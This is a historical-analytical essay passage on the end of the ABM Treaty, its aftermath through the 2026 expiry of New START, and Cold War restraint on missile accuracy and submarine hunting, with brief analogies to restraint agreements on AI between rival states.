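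## The 2002 withdrawal and what followed

The ABM Treaty ended on June 13, 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was withdrawing. The United States had kept to the treaty's limits for almost thirty years, including ten after the Soviet Union collapsed. During the 1980s the treaty survived a serious Soviet violation and an attempt by the Reagan administration to reinterpret it to avoid some of its limits. Both times, someone had the means to make the government responsible back down, but by 2001 no one did.

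### A violation that took six years to correct

An American satellite first detected the radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, after Soviet crews had been building it for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described the fear in Washington that it could become the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defense. But in a June 1986 report, kept secret until 2000, CIA analysts concluded that the radar would instead close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. Moscow had put it in the wrong place, they thought, to save money and stay close to transport.

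Soviet officials still knew that the radar violated the treaty. In a December 1986 note, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defense for the Communist Party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Hoffman (2010) made the note public in *The Glasnost tours*, and George Washington University posted the translation used here.

Because the treaty limited where radars could stand, nobody had to argue about Moscow's motives, which were probably innocent in this case. American supporters of the treaty could therefore condemn the radar as firmly as the treaty's opponents did. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith both criticized Moscow in print.

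It took American pressure to get the radar demolished. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range weapons, and in 1988 American officials called any such agreement "impossible" until he tore the radar down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. They also threatened to declare the radar a material breach of the ABM Treaty, which would have given Washington legal grounds to abandon the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for an agreed period in which neither side would withdraw from it, according to a record published by the Office of the Historian.

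Gorbachev dropped that condition in September 1989. The next month Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, comparing the radar station to the Egyptian pyramids. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier about winning concessions in exchange for it. Demolition started in the spring of 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

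### An attempt to reinterpret the limits

On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to test space-based defenses that used new technology. Smith complained that this would gut the treaty, and several NATO allies objected. Later that month, Secretary of State George Shultz calmed the allies by saying that Washington considered the broad interpretation justified but would keep to the narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*.

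The Senate made it hard for Reagan to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow expanded "Star Wars" testing. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended the broad interpretation from the treaty's text and negotiating history. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, opposed it on the basis of what Nixon's officials had told senators before they voted on the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. In 1987 the Foreign Relations Committee argued in a report that a president could not reinterpret a treaty alone. The Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing* noted that the dispute could affect Reagan's hopes for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

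Congress also used its control of funding to limit missile defense. Reagan asked for $5.8 billion in 1988, the Senate approved $4.5 billion and the House $3.1 billion, and the final law in effect ruled out tests that only the broad interpretation would permit. When senators approved the intermediate-range treaty in 1988, they attached a condition barring presidents from later adopting a different meaning from the one they had accepted.

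The Senate won partly because Reagan gave up little. According to an internal American paper that the State Department has published, the traditional interpretation allowed the entire $26 billion, five-year research program, even if Congress funded it fully. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that this interpretation was already keeping scientists from building on their early breakthroughs, but nobody had a weapon close to deployment. The episode is good evidence that a legislature can hold a president to a limit, but weaker evidence that it would if the weapon worked.

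### Reagan's offer to share the shield

Gorbachev feared that a working American defense would give the United States a first-strike advantage, as the Nuclear Museum explains. At the Reykjavik summit on October 11, 1986, Reagan told him that the United States neither had nor wanted the ability to strike first and block the retaliation, according to the American record posted by the National Security Archive. Reagan proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and share the benefits of strategic defense. He also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had once had a nuclear monopoly and could have dictated to the whole world, but had not.

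Reagan was right to tie the two parts of the offer together. Suppose each side kept 1,000 missiles and had a shield that could stop 100. If a first strike destroyed 900 of the victim's missiles, the attacker's shield would stop the remaining 100. Whoever attacked first would escape retaliation, so equal shields would leave both sides more afraid than before.

The next morning Reagan said that the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because technology that everyone had would threaten no one. Gorbachev wanted something he could check much sooner, so he asked for ten years in which neither side could leave the ABM Treaty and both would confine work on space defenses to laboratories. He argued that while both sides were giving up missiles, each had to be certain that the other could not act behind its back. Reagan asked what the hell they were defending, since the treaty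 protected nobody and only ensured that the victim of an attack could retaliate.

The journalist Christopher Klein writes that the summit broke down over the word "laboratory" and quotes Reagan's diary: "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." The National Security Archive (2006) judges that the agreement would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that the two sides had not yet developed.

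Reagan appears to have meant his offer to share a missile shield. But he would have left office long before the United States had one, and by the time it did, the Soviet Union would have had far fewer missiles with which to press a later president to keep the promise. Gorbachev's alternative was stronger, but the ten-year commitment he proposed would have expired in 1996, when Russia was in no position to seek an extension.

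### A treaty without its second signatory

In the last months of the Soviet Union, Moscow began to accept missile defense. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* treats Gorbachev's announcement of October 5, 1991, as a startling breakthrough after six years of fruitless talks in Geneva. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build a global defense together, an idea similar to what Reagan had once offered. Officials discussed the proposal that year, but the Clinton administration let it lapse.

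President Bill Clinton called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability and tried to adapt it. After Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the Pentagon wanted better defenses against such missiles, but the treaty did not specify how good they could become before they counted as defenses against long-range ones. In September 1997, American and Russian diplomats signed agreements that allowed interceptors with speeds of up to three kilometers a second, provided they were never tested against a target faster than five kilometers a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers. A long-range warhead travels at about seven kilometers a second. Like the 1972 treaty, the agreements used test flights to distinguish the two kinds of defense.

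For faster interceptors, the parties kept the same limit on test targets but let each government decide for itself whether a system complied. They also agreed that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would together replace the Soviet Union in the treaty.

Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate. He needed 67 votes, and Republicans held 55 seats. Many of them, led by Jesse Helms, argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, and wanted a vote so that they could end it. In April 2000 the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range weapons, but made Russia's participation depend on the Senate's approval of the 1997 agreements.

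Meanwhile, the case for a national missile defense had grown stronger. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which the Senate passed by 97 votes to 3, made it American policy to deploy a defense against limited attack as soon as technology allowed.

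Clinton asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. His negotiators tried to reassure Moscow with a paper, leaked in the spring of 2000, arguing that Russia would keep enough missiles on constant alert to overwhelm so small a defense. This was true, but they were in effect telling Russia that it could feel safe as long as it stayed ready to launch quickly. Putin, newly in office, refused the amendment. Two of the system's first three interception tests had failed, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy it to his successor.

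### Notice and reply

On May 1, 2001, Bush said in a speech at the National Defense University that the United States had to move beyond the constraints of the thirty-year-old ABM Treaty. His administration first tried to withdraw jointly with Russia, but the Russians declined its repeated requests over the following months.

The Pentagon kept to the limits while this went on. In October 2001 Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, postponed several tests in which radars would have tracked missiles, because they might have breached the treaty. After the September 11 attacks, Democrats on the Armed Services Committee dropped a provision they had written that would have required Congress to approve spending on any test that broke the treaty.

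Bush gave notice on December 13. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the diplomatic note. He said that the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorists and "rogue-state" missile attacks, and that hostility between Washington and Moscow was over. In the note, the State Department cited states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and said some had "recently" shown they were ready to use them against the United States.

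These grounds were odd in one respect, because the September 11 attackers used airliners, which no missile defense would have stopped. The note was also much broader than the danger it described. The United States reserved the right to defend its whole territory, its forces abroad and its allies, without saying how large the defense might grow. Bush promised to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and said he wanted a formal relationship with Russia that would outlast both presidents.

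Putin's response was mild. He called the withdrawal a mistake but said "with full certainty" that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defenses (Putin 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision*). He warned against a legal vacuum and asked for "radical, irreversible and verifiable" cuts to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads on each side. The White House welcomed his assurance that Russia was safe (White House 2001, *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*).

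Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop President Bush from withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without the consent of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case. On the day the treaty ended, Bush said the task was to deploy defenses against limited attacks (Bush, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2002). Two days later, crews broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

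### Why the United States left when it did

Russia's weakness had made it less risky for the United States to leave the ABM Treaty. In 2001 the Russian economy was about a thirty-fifth the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and Russia was already retiring missiles it could not afford to replace. Leaving in 1985 would have risked a new arms race, but Bush risked only a Russian complaint. This fits the pattern of a commitment problem, in which a state abandons an agreement once a shift in power lets it do so without penalty. But the balance of power had shifted by 1992, and Clinton stayed in the treaty for eight years, because Russia's weakness did not in itself give the United States a reason to leave.

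The threat from North Korea and Iran was a reason to build a small defense, but it did not require the United States to leave the ABM Treaty. Clinton's proposed amendment would have allowed more interceptors than the 44 the country eventually built. Russia refused that amendment in 2000, which is the best argument for Bush's decision to withdraw. However, Putin spoke of some flexibility in the autumn of 2001, and the administration did not want a revised limit because it wanted to test at sea, in the air and in space without needing anyone's permission.

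That preference came from the Republican Party, which had been campaigning against the treaty since the mid-1990s. Democrats voted overwhelmingly for a limited defense in 1999 but mostly hoped to amend the treaty to allow it. Al Gore, who also hoped to amend it, lost the presidency by 537 votes in Florida. If he had won, the treaty would probably have lasted several more years in some form.

The ABM Treaty's exit clause was the least important factor in the withdrawal. Without it, a determined government could have argued that circumstances had changed too much for the treaty to bind it, as Senator Helms was already doing. But withdrawing with six months' notice spared Bush the embarrassment of breaking his country's word and let him complete the withdrawal within one term. If the treaty had required five years' notice, it would have remained in force until December 2006, and voters could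 have changed course in the 2004 presidential election.

### What changed in Russia

The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which give an enemy a reason to strike first because destroying one silo eliminates several warheads. In 2010 Russia began fielding the Yars, a mobile missile of this kind. The withdrawal ended START II, but the treaty had never taken effect because the Senate refused to consider the 1997 agreements.

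Putin got part of what he asked for in the Moscow Treaty, which he and Bush signed on May 24, 2002. Each side agreed to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspections of its own to verify the cuts, and the cuts were reversible because neither side had to destroy any warheads. The treaty also expired on the day its limit took effect, and either side could leave on three months' notice, half what the ABM Treaty had required.

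Supporters of the withdrawal point out that no arms race followed, though the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty Threatens US and International Security* had warned that leaving might provoke one. Under the Moscow Treaty and its successor, New START, the limit on each country's strategic warheads fell from 6,000 in 2001 to 1,550 in 2018, though the counting rules differed. Russia would have cut its forces with or without the ABM Treaty, because many of its Soviet missiles were reaching the end of their lives. But the critics' forecast was wrong for at least ten years.

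In March 2018, Putin showed the Russian parliament a set of new weapons that he presented as a response to the 2002 withdrawal. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile able to attack over the South Pole; Avangard, a maneuvering glide vehicle; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, an underwater drone. He said that if Russia did nothing, American defenses would eventually make its nuclear forces worthless. Russia put Avangard into service in December 2019, and in October 2025 it announced long-range tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon.

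The United States then had 44 interceptors, a number it had reached only in 2017. Even if every one had destroyed a warhead, they would have stopped less than 3 percent of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia. Putin's claim makes sense only as a fear of what an unlimited program might become, and the withdrawal had removed the limit. His assurance in 2001 was accurate about the defenses of the day, and he also had good reason not to look frightened.

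Some of these weapons would exist without the withdrawal. Soviet engineers began work on a glide vehicle in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force, in response to Reagan's missile defense program. Russia also needed a successor to the aging, Ukrainian-built missile that Sarmat replaces. Burevestnik and Poseidon are harder to explain without missile defense, since their main advantage is avoiding it. The withdrawal probably contributed most to those two, and it gave Russian weapons designers an argument for funding the rest.

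Moscow also tried to replace the limit it had lost. In the New START talks of 2009 and 2010, it obtained a sentence in the preamble acknowledging that offensive and defensive weapons are related, and a ban on converting missile launchers to hold interceptors. In 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev asked for a legally binding guarantee that NATO's planned defenses in Europe would not be aimed at Russia. The Obama administration said it had no intention of aiming them at Russia but offered only a political assurance, partly because the Senate would have rejected anything more.

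### What changed in China

China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, but the withdrawal threatened it more than it threatened Russia. In 2002 China had about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States, nearly all in silos. Pimpale estimates that one interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If a first strike left two Chinese missiles with one warhead each, and the defender fired four interceptors at each warhead, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each warhead and a 92 percent chance of stopping both, assuming the shots were independent. If 50 warheads survived a first strike today, the 44 interceptors could engage only 11 of them at four per warhead, and at least 39 would get through.

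A larger arsenal is therefore a sensible answer to the American defense, and China has built one. It had put multiple warheads on some of its silo missiles by 2015, and in 2021 researchers studying satellite images found that it was digging roughly 300 new silos. Drawing on Chinese military writings, Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan attribute much of the change in China's posture to fear of American missile defenses combined with more accurate conventional and nuclear strikes (*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, 2023).

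The timing of China's buildup makes it harder to attribute to the withdrawal. China's warhead count grew slowly for more than fifteen years after 2002, then doubled within a few years. By then China was much richer, Xi Jinping wanted a military to match its status, and a war over Taiwan had become easier to imagine. The treaty had also never protected China very well. It allowed 100 interceptors at one site, enough to fire four at each of 25 warheads, which was more than China had that could reach the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union had chosen that limit so that neither's defenses would threaten the other's deterrent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI could likewise leave Pakistan or North Korea exposed.

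The treaty's end removed any reason for China to expect that the American defense would stay small. Chinese officials objected to Golden Dome on those grounds. In May 2025 a foreign ministry spokeswoman said the project had strong offensive implications and urged Washington to abandon it. Two weeks earlier Xi and Putin had called it "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement and accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms. The Kremlin's spokesman was more relaxed. He called the project a sovereign matter for the United States but suggested it would make new arms talks necessary.

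### New START expires

New START was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed eighteen on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it was bound to expire on February 5, 2026.

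Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing the limits for a year if the United States did too. He added that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the effort. Trump at first called the offer a good idea, then rejected it on the day the treaty lapsed, saying he wanted experts to negotiate a better treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

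Those six months ended without negotiations. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva complained that the United States had declared itself ready to use its spare capacity for more warheads (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington still wanted a better agreement that included China, and that there was no dialogue. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

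On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. They committed to maintaining strategic stability, agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the text in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no limits or timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

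The meeting may still matter. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked him to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their buildup, which he said would be hard for him. Meanwhile, all three countries are looking to increase their deployed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

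How much of this goes back to 2002 is uncertain. Perry World House (2026) attributes the failure to replace New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's buildup. Missile defense contributed to the worries about China, but neither problem began with it. The withdrawal's clearest effect is on what a new agreement would have to contain. Russia and China now want limits on defenses as well as warheads, but the Senate stated in its approval of New START that the treaty would not constrain American missile defense.

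### What a rival can learn from the exit

The United States was still complying with the treaty in its last months, even postponing radar tests, and then withdrew. Its compliance was therefore a poor guide to whether it would stay. Inspectors could have confirmed in 2001 that it was obeying every article, but a Russian planner who concluded from this that it would remain in the treaty would have been wrong by 2002.

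A rival also can't count on the leader to stay just because it has little to gain from leaving. Bush gave up a limit that reassured two nuclear powers for a defense that has never had more than 44 interceptors. He could decide to leave without wanting domination, because he thought the limit was obsolete and his party disliked being bound.

The consequences of leaving the ABM Treaty came too late to influence the decision. Bush faced almost none of them, because the Russian weapons appeared in 2018 and China's silos in 2021, under later presidents. By 2001, leaving the treaty carried no penalty of the kind Patell and Guest propose. It had carried one in the 1970s and 1980s, because the Soviet Union could answer a large American defense with thousands more warheads.

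The same dates can be read more hopefully. The treaty lasted thirty years, including a decade after the rivalry it was meant for had ended and the balance had tipped. That is a long time in which to adapt, and on Patell and Guest's account, a promise of restraint in AI may only have to last until the rival catches up.

Russia also had much longer than six months to prepare. Congress made national missile defense official policy in 1999, and the first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. During those five years, anyone could follow the project through budgets, test flights and construction photographs. A rival worried about software could not count on that much warning. It would do better to insist on a long period in which neither side could withdraw, as Gorbachev did at Reykjavik, while it still had something to offer in return.

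## Cold War restraint on warhead accuracy and submarine hunting

The ABM Treaty left both superpowers free to make their warheads more accurate and to hunt each other's missile submarines. American officials held back on accuracy for a few years, and the Carter administration disavowed any effort to threaten Soviet missile submarines. These assurances were not part of any agreement with Moscow, and they did not last.

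### Nixon's assurance to Senator Brooke

In testimony released in October 1969, General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that his service was working toward a "hard target killer", a warhead accurate and powerful enough to destroy a reinforced missile silo. The United States was about to field missiles with several independently targeted warheads, so one missile might destroy several silos.

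Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Nixon about Ryan's remark. Nixon replied on December 29 that there was no "current" program to give these missiles the ability to destroy hard targets, and that American forces existed to deter and not to threaten a first strike. His statement was accurate, but the memos and drafts in the White House's *Brooke Letter* (1972), a declassified file, show how little it promised. Ten days before Nixon's reply, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard had told the Air Force to put off any serious consideration of a more powerful warhead until the outcome of the arms talks with Moscow was clearer, a pause meant to protect the negotiations.

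Nixon also defended warhead research in the letter. Engineers were looking for ways to get warheads through Soviet defenses, and he conceded that some of the same methods could increase accuracy and yield.

The administration repeated its assurance for two more years. In November 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Brooke that the Pentagon was not seeking any weapon that others could reasonably think had first-strike potential. According to Brooke, the Senate Armed Services Committee also limited a warhead research program to accuracies and yields too low for attacking silos. In October 1971 Senator James Buckley proposed extra money to improve the warheads on two American missiles, the Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, for counterforce. The Pentagon opposed the extra money because such weapons "might provide an incentive for the Soviets to strike first". John Stennis,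 who chaired the committee, remarked that the Pentagon did not often turn down money. The amendments failed.

The promise limited the weapons the Pentagon would buy, but not its choice of targets. According to a White House staff memo of 1972, the American war plan gave first priority to Soviet missile silos under all circumstances. Laird's planning guidance ruled out buying forces to limit damage in a large nuclear war, but let commanders plan to limit damage with the forces they had. The staff estimated that the United States could already destroy more than half of the Soviet Union's land-based long-range missiles, and that improvements under way would raise that share to almost 70 percent by 1975.

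### Why the assurance lapsed

Soon after Nixon signed the ABM Treaty, Laird asked Congress for another $20 million to develop more powerful warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon. He did not tell the White House first. Brooke read about the program in the *New York Times* and wrote to Nixon again in August 1972. He argued that the United States would object if the Soviets built such a warhead, so it could hardly build one itself. He also warned that both sides might respond by adding missiles or adopting launch on warning.

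The Pentagon said it might need the new warheads against command posts and nuclear storage sites. Philip Odeen's staff at the White House told Henry Kissinger that their main purpose was to destroy silos, and they doubted that the larger warhead was worth having.

Their doubts make sense mathematically. The area over which an explosion is strong enough to crush a silo grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds, while the area over which warheads scatter grows with the square of their typical miss distance. The chance of destroying a silo therefore depends on the ratio

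yield^(2/3) / (miss distance)².

The Pentagon hoped to cut the Minuteman III's typical miss from about 300 meters to 140, partly through better software, and to raise its warhead's yield from 170 kilotons to up to 500. Better accuracy would multiply the ratio by about 4.6, and the larger warhead only by about two. Odeen's staff estimated that if 1,000 Minuteman IIIs attacked 1,600 Soviet silos, 115 silos would survive with better accuracy alone and 35 with both improvements. Even then, Soviet submarines and bombers could do unacceptable damage.

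The staff argued that the United States should respond to Soviet counterforce weapons by making its own missiles harder to destroy. But they also saw "a large measure of inevitability" in both sides acquiring counterforce weapons, because small improvements in accuracy would add up.

Nixon's aides did not want to give Senator Brooke a candid answer. Brooke was about to speak at the Republican convention, and the Senate was still considering the agreement on offensive missiles. One aide wrote that the matter "should be fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue". An early draft of the reply ruled out any program "of a first strike character", but *Senator Brooke's Letter* (Kennedy 1972), the version that the White House sent to the Pentagon for Laird to sign, rules out only "superfluous or provocative programs".

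James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, openly abandoned the assurance. In January 1974 he announced that the United States would plan limited strikes on military targets, including silos, and in his next budget he requested better guidance and a more powerful warhead for the Minuteman. He argued that a president needed choices other than destroying Soviet cities, a concern Nixon had raised publicly in 1970. He also cited the Soviet Union's first tests of independently targeted warheads in 1973, on missiles that could carry much heavier loads than American ones. Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire tried to cut the money for accuracy and yield, but the Senate voted him down. The Air Force began fielding the new warhead in 1979.

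The assurance lapsed easily because few of its supporters cared about restraint for its own sake. Brooke did, but the Joint Chiefs had always wanted weapons that could destroy silos, and Packard had mainly wanted to protect the arms talks, a reason that disappeared once Nixon had his agreements. The Soviet tests then weakened Brooke's argument, which relied partly on both sides holding back. Nixon had also made his promise to a senator, so Moscow had no agreement to invoke when Schlesinger dropped it.

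In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that missiles became more accurate because particular organizations wanted and paid for it, not because progress was inevitable. For years the Navy was content with less accurate missiles because it meant to use them in retaliation against cities, which are large targets. If MacKenzie is right, a firmer promise of restraint could have slowed progress considerably, because hardly anyone except the armed forces needed such precise guidance.

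### Following Soviet missile submarines

Until 1965, American officials said openly that the United States would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war, according to *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986). Washington then made assured destruction its official strategy, but the Navy kept getting better at finding submarines.

Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines that carried them had to leave their Arctic bases and enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten the United States. The U.S. Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. This bends sound waves back toward the layer where they travel slowest, and noise trapped there can carry for hundreds of miles.

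SOSUS gave the Navy a submarine's rough location, and patrol aircraft and attack submarines then found it. The naval analyst Owen Coté, quoted in Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), writes that American submarines followed some Soviet missile submarines for their entire patrols. When they lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again.

The attack submarine *Batfish* carried out one such operation in 1978. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep*, its orders were to follow a Soviet missile submarine for a whole patrol without being noticed. Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had indicated that the submarine was probably leaving port, according to the Submarine Force Museum. *Batfish* found it in the Norwegian Sea on March 17, followed it for 51 hours and lost it in a storm. The Navy sent a patrol aircraft to help,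 and *Batfish* regained contact and followed the submarine for another 44 days. Trailing at close range risked collisions, and in 1970 alone American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

In 1973 the Soviet Union began deploying Delta submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The submarines did not have to pass the American sensors, and the rest of the Soviet navy could protect them. Those waters were also too shallow for listening at very long range. The U.S. Navy adapted by towing long sonar arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, recalled that the U.S. Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew which were in port and which were at sea. He was confident that it could do "something quite serious" to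 them at very short notice.

It is less clear how many Soviet missile submarines the U.S. Navy could have sunk. Military planners assumed that following one missile submarine would take five attack submarines (Regehr 2018, *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic*). In the 1980s the Soviet Union had about 65 missile submarines and usually kept 80 to 90 percent of them in port. Following the 7 to 13 at sea would have taken 35 to 65 attack submarines, which was just possible for a navy building toward 100. If the whole Soviet force had gone to sea, following it would have taken more than 300. The Navy could not have followed them all, and would have had to catch the rest near their ports.

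The American advantage also depended on Soviet submarines being noisy. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began spying for Moscow in the late 1960s, and his spy ring helped the Soviets learn how vulnerable their submarines were. In 1978 the Soviet Union introduced the Victor III attack submarine, which was quieter than the Navy expected. By the mid-1980s its successor, the Akula, was nearly as quiet as American submarines. Soviet missile submarines remained noisier, so the Navy could still hope to track them.

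### Proposals to leave missile submarines alone

In the 1970s, strategists, peace researchers and some military planners began to worry about the hunt for missile submarines. They proposed sanctuaries, areas of ocean that antisubmarine forces would agree not to enter. Regehr explains that if Soviet submarines were safe in the Arctic, they would have no need to patrol near American coasts, from which their missiles would arrive with little warning. Their commanders would also have less reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of being sunk.

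The Carter administration came closest to accepting the principle. Its fiscal year 1980 report to Congress on the arms control effects of weapons programs said that American policy was not to develop a capability against missile submarines. The 1981 report ruled out only "a disarming first strike". The Reagan administration kept that wording for 1982 and dropped the denial for 1983. Perse doubts that these statements ever reassured Moscow, since admirals were saying something different. In 1977 Vice Admiral Robert Kaufman said that all enemy submarines would be "fair game" in a conventional war.

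In a 1987 speech at Murmansk, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed limits on antisubmarine patrols in northern waters. American arms control advocates had also raised the idea of sanctuaries in unofficial meetings with Soviet experts, according to the Naval Submarine League. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the U.S. Navy, dismissed the Soviet effort as a "new peace offensive" that would make it harder to deter an attack on Europe.

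The US government refused to accept any new limits on naval operations. Oceans separated the United States from its allies, so it depended on free movement at sea far more than the Soviet Union did. A sanctuary for missile submarines would have added little protection for American ones, which already hid in the open ocean, where the Soviet navy could seldom find them. Washington would have given up a useful ability to hunt Soviet missile submarines there. Soviet attack submarines could also have sheltered in the same waters.

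The Pentagon told Congress that there was no practical way to separate operations against missile submarines from those against attack submarines. A sanctuary for missile submarines would also have been hard to enforce. A government could prove a violation only by detecting an intruder that was trying to stay hidden, and publishing the evidence would show its rival how good its own sensors were.

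The dispute has since extended to China, which has asked the United States and its allies not to threaten its missile submarines. Regehr cites a 2018 Navy document that describes the main role of American attack submarines as holding an adversary's strategic assets at risk.

### The Maritime Strategy

In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, Trost's predecessor, published the Maritime Strategy, the Navy's plan for a conventional war with the Soviet Union. American forces would advance into Soviet home waters and sink submarines there, including those carrying nuclear missiles. Watkins argued that this would shift the nuclear balance and make escalation less attractive to Moscow. It would also force the best Soviet attack submarines to stay home as guards instead of attacking convoys carrying reinforcements to Europe.

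The political scientist Barry Posen had warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that operations like these could cause the escalation they were supposed to prevent. Soviet leaders who were losing their missile submarines could not have been sure that a nuclear first strike was not coming next. Stefanick (1986), who in recent work expects missile submarines to stay hidden for decades, examined the plan for the Federation of American Scientists. The federation compared the plan to a "full-court press" and warned that it might also threaten the submarines' bases.

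Watkins's article probably did not surprise Moscow. Perse reviewed official American statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they had implied the same intention throughout. In 1982 the computer company Control Data even advertised its sonar processing in defense magazines with pictures of five Soviet submarines, four of which carried ballistic missiles. American naval intelligence reported that Soviet ships and submarines practiced protecting the missile submarines in a large exercise in 1984.

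### Whether Washington was restrained at all

This record fits well with Green's argument that Washington used arms control to move the competition toward technology. After limiting its defenses, the United States kept developing ways to destroy Soviet weapons before launch. Long and Green also describe secret intelligence work, some of it aimed at mobile launchers. In July 1985, the same year the Soviet Union fielded the truck-mounted SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent program to target such missiles. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. The government worked on intercepting the launchers' radio traffic and on a stealthy drone that would fly over Soviet territory to track them, but it canceled the drone after the Cold War.

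Secrecy is only a partial explanation, though. Schlesinger announced his change of policy, the Senate debated it, and Watkins published his strategy in a journal. The parts Washington really hid were submarine tracking and codebreaking, which Soviet satellites could not photograph.

Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects opponents to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence is still classified, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked. The record of the 1991 Gulf War is also discouraging, since aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, that Iraqi crews avoided radio, and that an attacker using nuclear weapons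 would not need such exact locations.

People who believe that deterrence was stable can still accept that Washington sought an advantage. Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that the search for one was futile, because neither superpower could escape its vulnerability to the other. Odeen's staff had reached a similar conclusion about silos in 1972. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had around ten thousand long-range warheads, and no American president behaved as though he could safely destroy them.

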